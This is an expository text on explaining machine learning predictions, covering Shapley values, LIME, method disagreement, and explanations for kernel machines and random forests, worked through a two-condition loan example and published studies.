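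Interventional values also depend on the reference data, because they average comparisons with each data point. At (1,0), eight of the ten points are (1,1) or (0,0), and comparison with either gives x₁ a value of zero. All of x₁'s 0.05 comes from the single point at (0,1). Removing that point from the reference data would reduce x₁'s value to zero without changing the model.

### How KernelSHAP estimates the values

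With 20 features, the Shapley formula requires evaluating the value function on over a million sets of features. For trees and some kernel machines, there are algorithms that use the model's structure to compute Shapley values exactly and quickly. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and uses a regression much like LIME's instead of evaluating every set.

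KernelSHAP draws a sample of feature sets. For each set it keeps the known features, fills in the others from reference data, runs the model and averages the outputs, which gives an estimate of v(S). It then fits a linear model with one coefficient per feature. A set with s of the n features gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set with one known feature has 70 times the weight of a set with five. For the empty set and the full set the weight is infinite, so the fit must match the average output and the prediction exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with all sets included, the coefficients of this regression are the Shapley values.

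We can check the result for the input (1,0) by hand. The interventional v(1) is 0.1 above the average of 0.4, and v(2) is 0.4 below it. These differences add up to −0.3, but the coefficients must add up to −0.4. Because the two sets have equal weight, least squares splits the missing −0.1 evenly between the coefficients, which gives 0.05 and −0.45, as before.

### Eight methods as one

The table lists several explanations of the two-condition function. The LIME rows use all four inputs, as above. The last two rows give Shapley values computed relative to a single reference point instead of the whole dataset.

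| Method and setting | x₁ and x₂ at (1,1) | x₁ and x₂ at (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, interventional | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.05, −0.45 |
| Shapley, observational | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, −0.6 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| LIME, σ = 2 | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| Shapley, reference (0,0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley, reference (1,1) | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

These numbers are correct for the tree, the network and the kernel machine alike. The explanations can differ if a method uses other inputs. Some versions of LIME add random noise to each feature. With a little noise around (1,1), they give the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) coefficients of 1 and 1. They give the tree coefficients of 0 and 0, because its output stays constant until an input crosses a split. A tree and a network that also agreed between the yes/no inputs would get the same explanation.

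Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) give a general explanation of such differences in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They prove that eight popular methods all perform local function approximation, meaning that each finds the linear model that best imitates the original in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and in the loss function, which measures how bad the imitation is.

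LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion (which tests features one at a time) switch features on and off and compare the model's outputs. The LIME variant C-LIME adds random noise instead. The other four methods compare gradients rather than outputs, so they need a model with usable gradients, such as a neural network. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input, and the plain gradient is its limit as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients while scaling the whole input up from zero, and gradient times input is its limit close to the original input. Some well-known methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, don't fit this scheme.

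Han and colleagues also prove that if the simple model can't reproduce the original everywhere, any explanation that works well in one neighbourhood works badly in another. They call this a "no free lunch" theorem. For the two-condition function, as LIME's kernel gets narrower, its explanation of (1,1) approaches x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is right at (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) but gives −1 at (0,0), where the true output is 0. A wide kernel gives 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.25, which is off by 0.25 on all four inputs, the smallest maximum error a linear explanation can have.

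Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods by testing whether each can recover the original model when that model is linear. This is a reasonable minimum requirement, but it doesn't determine which neighbourhood to use for a nonlinear model, since that choice depends on what the user wants to know.

### How often methods disagree

People often run several methods on the same prediction and get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools at work. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method, and 21 had often met disagreement. They mostly look at which features rank highest, in what order and with what sign, and 24 said that the numbers themselves are not comparable across methods.

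Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the features for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of less than 10% of the 11 most important words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, gave almost uncorrelated rankings (0.001).

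Much of this pattern fits Han and colleagues' scheme. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients. In each pair, one method is a limiting case of the other. Methods from different pairs mostly disagreed, as expected if they approximate the model in different neighbourhoods.

Some explanations only appear to disagree. In the table above, LIME gives x₂ a coefficient of 0.73 at (1,0), while the interventional Shapley value of x₂ is −0.45. LIME's coefficient means that raising x₂ would raise the output. The Shapley value means that x₂, by being 0, has pulled the output below average. These statements are compatible, but a user who saw only two bars of opposite colours could easily miss that. One data scientist told Krishna and colleagues about a similar reversal in a loan denial, where one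 explanation gave bankruptcy a positive contribution and another gave it a negative one, and called this a clear disagreement.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses about how they resolve disagreements, practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

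### Models built to mislead the methods

The freedom to choose inputs also creates a security problem. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues noticed that the altered inputs these methods create often look quite unlike real data. A dishonest developer could therefore build a model that discriminates against real people but appears unbiased on the artificial inputs. To demonstrate this, Slack and colleagues built models that decided real cases purely by race or gender, using data on criminal defendants, crime in US communities and German loans. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any test case. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to defend against such attacks.

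LIME and SHAP were right about these models in one sense, since they summarised how the models behave on the inputs they tested. But those inputs were not the ones that mattered to the people affected. This is a serious weakness in audits, where the audited company has a motive to cheat. It matters less for developers debugging their own models, although even a model built with no intent to deceive can behave oddly on inputs unlike its training data.

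### Do explanations belong to the procedure?

These results support the view that an explanation is a product of the procedure. The same function can get many different attributions, and models from different families get identical ones if they compute the same function. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Sarpong and Commey think the choice of value function often matters most for Shapley values, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices alongside results. They also argue that when two methods conflict, it usually makes no sense to ask which one is correct.

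But the function limits how much the procedure can matter. If a model is linear, LIME recovers the same coefficients at every kernel width, and Han and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement for networks was similar to or stronger than for logistic regression, and suggest that it may grow with a model's complexity. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control during training.

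An explanation can also get facts about a model wrong, at least when the model splits neatly into parts. In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) built thousands of models as sums of separate terms, so they knew each term's contribution in advance. When a term involved several features, they compared its contribution with the explanation's total for those features, which avoided having to divide the contribution among them. SHAP was the most accurate of the five methods they tested, but all five began to fail as the number of features and interactions grew.

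These methods also do not account for the advantage of a readable form. At (1,1), the two-split tree and the four-term RBF sum both have Shapley values of 0.3 for each input, although only the tree is easy to read. Sarpong and Commey define interpretability as a property of a model: how well people can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone. By that definition, an attribution could be perfectly accurate without making the model more interpretable.

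The values 0.3 and 0.3 also do not determine the function. The linear model 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 0.2 has the same average output over the ten points, the same prediction at (1,1) and the same Shapley values there, but at (1,0) it gives 0.4 instead of 0. Someone who saw only the explanation could not tell whether a loan requires both conditions or each condition adds to the score. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that this problem is general, and that such explanations become informative only when combined with assumptions about how simple or stable the function is.

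## How are kernel machines explained?

Model-agnostic methods work on kernel machines but don't use the way these machines compute their output. That output is a constant b plus a weighted sum of similarities to training points, and several other methods use this form. Some take an explanation directly from the sum. Others first rearrange the sum so that the explanation refers to features instead of training cases.

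### Training points and feature weights

Each term aᵢk(x, zᵢ) belongs to one training point, so the terms divide a prediction exactly among the training points. The four-term RBF machine for the two-condition function outputs 1 at (1,1), which is the sum of 2.50 from the training point (1,1), −0.92 each from (1,0) and (0,1), and 0.34 from (0,0). A bank could use such a list to show which past applicants counted for and against a new one.

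But a term does not measure how much the prediction depends on that case being in the training data. Suppose someone retrains the machine without (0,0), again choosing the weights to reproduce the remaining cases exactly. Its output at (1,1) is still 1, even though the term for (0,0) was 0.34. Leaving out (1,0) or (0,1) instead makes no difference either, but leaving out (1,1) reduces the output to 0. So the "influence" of a training point can mean the size of its term or the effect of retraining without it, which can be quite different.

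With a linear kernel, the cases merge into one weight per feature, as in the machine 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3. As in linear regression, a feature's contribution is its weight times its difference from the average. If each feature averages 0.5, each contributes 2(1 − 0.5) = 1 at (1,1). *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) applies the same formula to mildly nonlinear models, where it uses the gradient instead of the weights and is only an approximation.

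An RBF kernel can also have a separate width, or lengthscale, for each feature. If the width is large, differences in the feature hardly affect similarity, so the feature matters little. *RKHS-SHAP* (Chau, Hu and colleagues, 2021) lists three drawbacks of using widths as explanations. The widths describe the whole model rather than a single prediction, often come from a list that a person chose in advance, and are hard to compare between yes/no features and continuous ones.

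### Gradients of the decision function

The gradient of a function gives the rate at which its output changes as each input increases. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using the gradient of a classifier's predicted probability to explain single predictions. For an RBF kernel machine, the gradient of f has a simple formula:

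∂f/∂xⱼ = Σ aᵢ k(x, zᵢ)(zᵢⱼ − xⱼ)/σ²,

where the sum runs over the training points and zᵢⱼ is the value of feature j at point i. Increasing xⱼ moves the input towards training points with higher values of that feature and away from those with lower values. The formula adds up the effects of these changes in similarity.

For the four-term RBF machine, the gradient at (1,1) is 0.58 for both inputs. At (1,0) it is 0 for x₁ and 0.96 for x₂, which correctly identifies the missing condition. At (0,0) it is 0 for both inputs, which is also correct because changing either input alone would not help. However, this is of little use to an applicant who fails both conditions.

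Baehrens and colleagues tested gradients on a Gaussian process classifier, a kernel method that outputs probabilities. The classifier predicted whether chemical compounds cause mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. They trained it on 2,000 compounds and explained its predictions for another 4,512. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures tend to cause mutations and that five tend to counteract them. Ranking all 142 by average gradient put nine of the ten harmful ones near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The five protective ones had a mean rank of 138.

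The gradients also revealed an exception to the overall pattern. Epoxides, one of the harmful substructures, had positive gradients in almost all the non-steroids that contained them, but gradients just below zero in almost all the steroids that did. Toxicologists had known since 1983 that epoxides do not have this harmful effect in steroids. A single importance score for epoxides would have hidden the exception. The agreement with known chemistry is good evidence that the model had learned some of it and that gradients can reveal what it learned. If the gradients had contradicted the chemistry, though, it would have been unclear whether the model or the explanation was wrong.

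Gradients can mislead far from the training data, where every RBF similarity fades to zero. Take a machine with just two support vectors of equal weight, (1,1) for class 1 and (0,0) for class 0, so that

f(x) = k(x, (1,1)) − k(x, (0,0)).

With σ = 1, the output at (3,3) is 0.018, which still means class 1. No increase in either input could change the class, although both gradients there are −0.036, which makes increasing either input appear to count against class 1. The output shrinks only because the point moves away from both support vectors.

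Baehrens and colleagues explain a support vector machine by taking the gradient of a second model that imitates it. The second model estimates the probability of a class as the share of an input's total similarity to the data that comes from points the machine assigns to that class. They choose the kernel width that makes the second model agree best with the machine's decisions. When distinguishing handwritten 2s from 8s, the two models disagreed on 2% of test images. The method uses only the machine's decisions, so two models that make the same decisions get the same explanation, even if they are different kinds of model.

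### Rewriting the machine as a network

Another remedy is to rewrite the kernel machine as a neural network and then use explanation methods made for networks. Researchers had already used this approach, called neuralization, on clustering and anomaly detection models. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) extended it to support vector machines with an RBF kernel in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*.

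Let P be the total weighted similarity of an input to the support vectors of class 1, and N the total for class 0. If b = 0, the machine outputs P − N and chooses class 1 when this is positive. Since P exceeds N exactly when log(P/N) is positive, a model that outputs 2σ² log(P/N) makes the same decisions. With one support vector on each side, taking the logarithm removes the exponentials and leaves a difference of two squared distances, in which the squares of the inputs cancel. For the machine with support vectors at (1,1) and (0,0), the result is

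g(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.

The gradient of g is 2 for both inputs everywhere, including at (3,3).

With more support vectors, the first layer of the network computes one such linear function for every pair of support vectors from opposite classes. The second layer takes a smooth maximum over the support vectors of class 1, and the third takes a smooth minimum over those of class 0. Bley and colleagues then use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers to the inputs. An explanation takes about twice as much computation as running the original machine. Layer-wise relevance propagation also works directly on linear support vector machines that classify texts by their words (*What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, 2016).

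Bley and colleagues compared their method with five others on 11 datasets. They removed features in the order of importance that each method gave and recorded how soon the machine's decision flipped. Their method came first or second on eight datasets. Its lead was largest on medical images. On breast scans it scored 0.04, against 0.19 for the next best method (lower is better). SHAP did slightly better on some datasets, even though Bley and colleagues allowed it only ten random orders of features. More computing time might have narrowed the gap on the others.

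A separate test of the rewriting applied the same simple method, gradient times input, to the original machine and to the network. The network's explanations were better on every dataset. The improvement came from a change in the function, not from the new representation itself. The rewriting preserves the machine's decisions but changes its output from P − N to a multiple of log(P/N), which is better behaved. A gradient depends only on the function, so if the network had computed the same function as the machine, the two explanations would have been identical.

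### Exact Shapley values for product kernels

For many kernels, the similarity of two inputs is a product with one factor per feature:

k(x, z) = k₁(x₁, z₁) · k₂(x₂, z₂) · … · k_d(x_d, z_d).

The RBF kernel has this form, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, use it to compute exact Shapley values quickly. Their value function replaces the kernel factor of every feature outside the known set S with 1:

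v(S) = Σ aᵢ · (product of kⱼ(xⱼ, zᵢⱼ) over the features j in S).

The constant b is left out because it cancels in what follows. An unknown feature contributes a factor of 1, so it drops out of the comparison, and the method needs no reference data.

Adding feature j to S multiplies each term by one more factor. Its marginal contribution is therefore

v(S with j) − v(S) = Σ aᵢ · [kⱼ(xⱼ, zᵢⱼ) − 1] · (product over S).

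The bracket does not depend on S, so it can stay outside the average over all sets. What remains is a weighted sum of products over every set of the other features. With 20 features there are over half a million such sets, but the Shapley weight depends only on the size of the set, so the algorithm needs just one total for each size. Those totals are the coefficients of a polynomial. For three other features with factors p, q and r,

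(1 + ps)(1 + qs)(1 + rs) = 1 + (p + q + r)s + (pq + pr + qr)s² + pqr·s³.

Multiplying out one bracket at a time gives all the totals without listing the sets. The algorithm also stores partial products from both ends of the list of features, so it doesn't have to start again for each feature. With d features and n training points, computing all d Shapley values takes O(d²n) time. The algorithm took 2.65 seconds for a machine with 1,000 features trained on a few hundred points.

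Sampling performs much worse when there are many features. Mohammadi and colleagues estimated the same values with a regression like KernelSHAP's. With 10 features, 200 sampled sets gave an average error of about 0.5%. With 50 features, the error exceeded 100% after 10,000 sets and fell to about 5% only after 100,000.

They also tested whether the exact values pick out the right features on three artificial problems in which only 17 of 50 features mattered. Their method did as well as or better than its competitors, and took about 2 seconds per prediction, compared with about 30 for the competitors. However, the competitors could sample at most 1,000 sets, which is very few for 50 features. The comparison is good evidence that the method is fast, but it doesn't show whether replacing a factor with 1 is the right way to leave out a feature.

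### One function with several sets of values

With this choice, both inputs to the two-condition function have a Shapley value of 0 at (1,1). (The calculations here are our own.) As before, the function uses the matching kernel with a single centre at (1,1) and weight 1. The kernel is a product of one factor per input, and each factor is 1 if its input matches the centre and 0 if not. At (1,1) both factors are already 1, so replacing them with 1 changes nothing and every v(S) is 1.

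Now take the kernel (1 + x₁z₁)(1 + x₂z₂), with centres at (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0) and weights +1, −1, −1 and +1. The machine computes

f(x) = (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) − (1 + x₁) − (1 + x₂) + 1 = x₁x₂,

which is the two-condition function again. With no features known, v is the sum of the weights, 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. With only x₁ known, it is 2 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 0, and by symmetry v(2) = 0 too. With both known, it is 1. Therefore

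φ₁ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½,

and φ₂ is also ½.

The two machines give the same output for every possible applicant, but one explanation assigns half of the approval to each condition and the other assigns none to either. The difference is not due to how the functions behave between the yes/no inputs, because a machine with the kernel x₁z₁ · x₂z₂ and a single centre at (1,1) also computes x₁x₂ for all real numbers, and its explanation assigns 0 to both conditions at (1,1). This procedure's explanations therefore depend on the representation as well as the function.

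In these examples, the kernel determines what leaving out a feature means. The factor 1 + xⱼzⱼ equals 1 when xⱼ = 0, so replacing it with 1 is the same as setting the feature to 0. The matching factor for the centre (1,1) equals 1 when xⱼ = 1, so replacing it with 1 is the same as setting the feature to 1. The results equal ordinary Shapley values with the reference points (0,0) and (1,1), respectively. The four-term RBF machine has no such reference point, because setting every factor to 1 would require an input that coincides with all four centres.

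| Kernel and centres | Product-kernel values at (1,1) | Product-kernel values at (1,0) | Interventional values at (1,1) | Interventional values at (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching kernel, one centre | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.05, −0.45 |
| x₁z₁ · x₂z₂, one centre | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.05, −0.45 |
| (1 + x₁z₁)(1 + x₂z₂), four centres | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.05, −0.45 |
| RBF with σ = 1, four centres | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.12, −0.50 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.05, −0.45 |

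Mohammadi and colleagues describe their value function as parameter-free, which is true once the kernel is fixed, but the kernel has its own parameters. If we refit the RBF machine with σ = 0.5, it still computes the two-condition function exactly on the four inputs, but the values at (1,1) fall from 0.31 to 0.11. With σ = 2, they rise from 0.31 to 0.36.

The interventional version of RKHS-SHAP, the earlier method by Chau and colleagues, avoids this. (An RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the space of functions that belongs to a kernel.) For each training point, it replaces the factors of the unknown features with the average of their product over the data, whereas the later method replaces them with 1. With the matching kernel at (1,1), v(1) is then the share of data points with x₂ = 1, which is 0.5, and v(none) is the share at (1,1), which is 0.4. These are the ordinary interventional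 value functions, so each input gets 0.3, whichever of the four kernels computes the function.

Chau and colleagues point out that this version is mathematically equivalent to KernelSHAP. They use the kernel form only to compute the averages faster, and they still sample sets of features and fit a regression. Their observational version uses a kernel regression to estimate how the features depend on each other, so the choice of kernel can affect the answer. On simulated data with known Shapley values, the observational version was more accurate than a competitor that assumed normally distributed features.

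A developer studying one machine may reasonably prefer the product-kernel values, since the kernel is that machine's measure of similarity. These values are harder to defend as reasons to give a loan applicant, because two banks with identical lending rules could give the same person different explanations if their programmers had chosen different kernels.

### Kernel machines that learn which features matter

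An ordinary kernel machine uses a kernel that people choose before training. It has no mechanism of its own for learning which features matter (*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, 2026). Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues added such a mechanism in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) and called the result a recursive feature machine. They published the work in *Science* in 2024.

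The method is based on the average gradient outer product (AGOP), a table with one row and one column per feature. To compute it, one takes the gradient at each training point, multiplies every pair of its entries, and averages the products over the data. The diagonal shows how strongly the output responds to each feature. An entry off the diagonal is positive if two features tend to push the output in the same direction, and negative if they tend to push it in opposite directions. For the RBF machine with σ = 1 and the ten data points, the table is

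| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| x₂ | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The two inputs matter equally and work in the same direction. A recursive feature machine trains a kernel machine, computes this table, and uses it to stretch the input space along the directions that matter most. It then repeats these steps, usually for no more than ten rounds. The table is part of the training, and people can also read it as an explanation.

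Radhakrishnan and colleagues took the idea from neural networks, where they found that the weights of trained layers closely track the same kind of table. One of their networks detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 91% accuracy, but its table highlighted the eyes. To check this, they replaced everyone's lips in the photographs with one person's, which lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27. Recursive feature machines achieved state-of-the-art results on two tabular benchmarks covering over 150 datasets.

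*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer version that divides the data with a decision tree and then trains a separate machine in each leaf. It had the lowest error on 100 regression datasets in a comparison with 31 other methods, and ranked third on 200 classification datasets. Accuracy matters for interpretation because people learn little about the data from a readable model that predicts badly.

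The tree also makes the explanations more specific. Beaglehole and colleagues constructed a function that depends on three features when x₀ is positive and on three different features otherwise. A single recursive feature machine would identify all seven features as relevant. xRFM split the data on x₀ and recovered the correct three features on each side.

The real data had no known answer to compare with. The tables highlighted longitude for Californian house prices and the number of concave points in biopsy images for breast cancer. Both are plausible, but a plausible table is weaker evidence than the lipstick experiment, which changed the inputs and measured the effect. Beaglehole and colleagues say the method still needs comparing with Shapley values and other measures of importance. The fast product-kernel algorithm often doesn't help here, because a table with off-diagonal entries mixes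 the features in the distance calculation, so the kernel no longer splits into one factor per feature.

Different functions can have the same table, as they can have the same Shapley values. If the loan requires either condition rather than both, an RBF machine built as the mirror image of the one above has exactly the same table on the ten data points.

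## How are random forests explained?

Explanation methods made for random forests reduce a forest's thousands of tests to something smaller, such as a score for each feature, a set of similar cases or a single tree. Some of these explanations depend only on the function the trees compute together, while others also depend on how the trees are built.

### Two scores for each feature

Impurity importance, or Gini importance in classification, measures how much a feature's splits reduce impurity during training. If a share p of a group of training points has output 1, the group's Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p). This is 0 when all the outputs are the same and 0.5 when they are evenly mixed. To score a split, the algorithm subtracts the average impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their size, from the impurity of the original group. It then multiplies the difference by the share of training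 points that reached the split. A feature's importance is the sum of its split scores in each tree, averaged over the trees.

Four of the ten points in the two-condition data have output 1, so their impurity is 0.48. A tree that tests x₁ first splits them into two groups of five, with impurities 0.32 and 0. The average impurity falls to 0.16, so x₁ gets a score of 0.32. The split on x₂ then reduces the impurity of half the points from 0.32 to 0, so x₂ gets a score of 0.16. A tree that tests x₂ first computes the same function, but the two scores are swapped.

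The order of the splits can even lower a feature's score when the feature matters more to the model. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example with two trees. The first assigns a disease risk of 80 to people with both fever and cough, and 0 to everyone else. The second assigns the same risks, plus 10 for anyone with a cough. Cough now matters more, so the second tree tests it before fever. For numerical outputs, the score is based on variance instead of Gini impurity, and by our calculation cough's score falls from 800 to 625.

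Random forests have their own version of permutation importance. The random sample used to grow each tree leaves out about 37% of the training points, called the tree's out-of-bag points. For each tree, the algorithm counts the errors on these points, shuffles one feature's values among them and counts again. The feature's score is the average increase in errors over all trees. This method needs no separate test data, but it measures the added errors of individual trees, which the forest's vote might have corrected.

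### Features with many values

A tree can split a yes/no feature in only one way, but it can divide four categories into two groups in seven ways, and twenty categories in 524,287 ways. With so many possible splits, one will probably separate the outputs well by luck.

*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) measured the effect on simulated data. Each dataset had 120 cases and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In 1,000 datasets where no feature was related to the output, Gini importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories.

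Permutation importance averaged about zero for every feature, as it should, but it fluctuated more for features with more categories. *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data* calls permutation importance free of the bias, which is true only of the average. An analyst with a single dataset could still find a useless 20-category feature ranked first.

In a second experiment, only the two-category feature affected the output. Permutation importance ranked this feature first in 93% of datasets when the chance of output 1 was 30% in one category and 70% in the other, but in only 41% when the chances were 40% and 60%. Gini importance failed to identify it even in the easier 30%/70% case.

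Strobl and colleagues then tried a forest that chooses features using a statistical test adjusted for the number of categories. It also samples training points without replacement, because duplicate points exaggerate chance patterns, especially for features with many categories. The success rates of permutation importance rose to 99% and 73%, and in the easier case the forest's error rate fell from 40% to 34%. The original forest had therefore been splitting on useless features, which made its predictions worse, so Gini importance was partly right about the model. Its scores would still be misleading as findings about the data. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) offers a corrected version of the measure that takes hardly any longer to compute.

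### Correlated features

Shuffling can also create impossible cases. Shuffling pregnancy status in medical data, for example, produces pregnant men. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) argues that such cases make permutation importance misleading, because they force the model to extrapolate to regions where it has seen no data.

Hooker and Mentch generated outputs as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had weight 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them in order of weight for forests, neural networks and linear models. They then gave x₁ and x₂ a correlation of 0.9. The ranking stayed the same for linear models, but for forests and networks, x₁ and x₂ ranked above the other features with weight 1, and often above one with weight 1.2.

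A smaller simulation helps to explain this. The output depended only on x₁, but x₂ was correlated with x₁. Where there was training data, the forest's predictions depended little on x₂. Almost no training data combined high x₁ with low x₂, so in that region some trees used the average from cases where both were high, and others used the average from cases where both were low. The forest's predictions did depend on x₂ there, and shuffling x₂ made it look important. The score was accurate for the function the forest computes, but it gave weight to inputs that hardly ever occur.

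As a remedy, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) proposed in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* to shuffle a feature only among cases with similar values of the features correlated with it. In the two-condition data, shuffling x₁ only among points with the same x₂ gives an error rate of 16% instead of 25%, since x₁ varies less once x₂ is fixed. Another remedy is to shuffle the feature and retrain. When Hooker and Mentch did this with data on bicycle rentals, temperature went from important to quite unimportant. But retraining produces a new model, so the result measures how much the training procedure depends on temperature to produce an accurate model. The original forest may still rely on temperature heavily.

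Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature experiment with a different standard of correctness. Hooker and Mentch had expected x₁ to tie with the other features of weight 1. Borgonovo and colleagues count only the information a feature adds to the other features, so the correct importance of x₁ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when x₂ is correlated with it. With their restricted shuffling, the estimates for the linear model and the network came close to the correct values. The forest's estimates varied more, perhaps partly because it fitted the formula less well (it explained 85% of the variance, against 99% for the others).

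Extrapolation can also affect forests less than other models. Borgonovo and colleagues trained several models on Boston house prices. When they restricted the shuffling, one feature's importance fell from about 220 to 0.72 for a linear regression with interaction terms, while the forest's scores changed much less. This is probably because a tree can only return averages of outputs from its training data. The regression had no such limit, and for one combination of features it predicted about −$1 million for a house worth $8,800.

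Whether a high score for correlated features is a fault depends on what the analyst wants to know. According to *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, a high score can be an advantage in genetics, where correlated markers may help researchers locate the relevant variant.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for single predictions of tree-based models. It has two versions, which differ in their value function.

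The path-dependent version, from Lundberg, Erion and Lee's paper, follows the input's branch wherever the tree tests a known feature. Where the tree tests an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training points that took it. The value v(S), where S is the set of known features, is the weighted average of the values at the leaves it reaches.

We can calculate this for the input (1,1) and the tree that tests x₁ first. With nothing known, v(none) = 0.4. If only x₁ is known, the input takes the branch x₁ = 1, where four of the five training points have output 1, so v(1) = 0.8. If only x₂ is known, half of the weight goes to each branch of the first test, so v(2) = 0.5. With both known, the output is 1. Therefore

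φ₁ = ½(0.8 − 0.4) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.45 and φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.4) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.15.

The two values swap for the tree that tests x₂ first. The table compares the methods on both trees. We calculated all the figures ourselves.

| Values for x₁ and x₂ | Tree that tests x₁ first | Tree that tests x₂ first |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.32, 0.16 | 0.16, 0.32 |
| Permutation importance | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
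| Path-dependent TreeSHAP at (1,1) | 0.45, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.45 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP at (1,0) | 0.2, −0.6 | 0.05, −0.45 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP at (1,1) | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP at (1,0) | 0.05, −0.45 | 0.05, −0.45 |

The path-dependent version mixes two value functions. In the first tree, v(1) = 0.8 is the observational value, because the tree records how often x₂ is 1 among points with x₁ = 1. It doesn't record how often x₁ is 1 among points with x₂ = 1, so the algorithm uses the overall share of points with x₁ = 1, which gives the interventional value, v(2) = 0.5.

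*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that more data does not solve this problem. It describes two trees that compute the same function and that a training algorithm would be about equally likely to produce. Path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks a different feature first for the two trees on at least 27% of inputs. The paper also notes that US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. With this method, the reason given could change even though the lending rule stayed the same. Interventional values avoid this because they depend only on the function and the reference data.

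The interventional version compares the input x with one reference point z at a time. At a test where x and z would take the same branch, it follows that branch. Where they would part, it follows both and notes which branch needs the feature's value from x and which needs it from z. Suppose that reaching a leaf takes a features from x and b features from z. Each of the a features then gains the leaf's value times

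(a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!,

which is the share of orders in which that feature comes after the other a − 1 and before all b. Each of the b features loses the leaf's value times a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!, for the same kind of reason. The algorithm adds up the leaves and averages over the reference points.

At x = (1,1), only the leaf with output 1 counts. When x is compared with each of the four points at (0,0), reaching that leaf requires both features from x, so each feature gets ½. Comparing x with (0,1) gives 1 to x₁, comparing it with (1,0) gives 1 to x₂, and comparing it with the four points at (1,1) gives nothing to either. The average for x₁ is (4 × ½ + 1)/10 = 0.3, and x₂ gets the same. The algorithm was already popular when Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, published what they describe as the first complete proof that it works.

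Both versions are fast because they never list all the sets of features. The path-dependent algorithm goes through each tree once and tracks the proportion of feature sets of each size that would reach each leaf. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. The interventional version takes longer with more reference points, and the software's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000.

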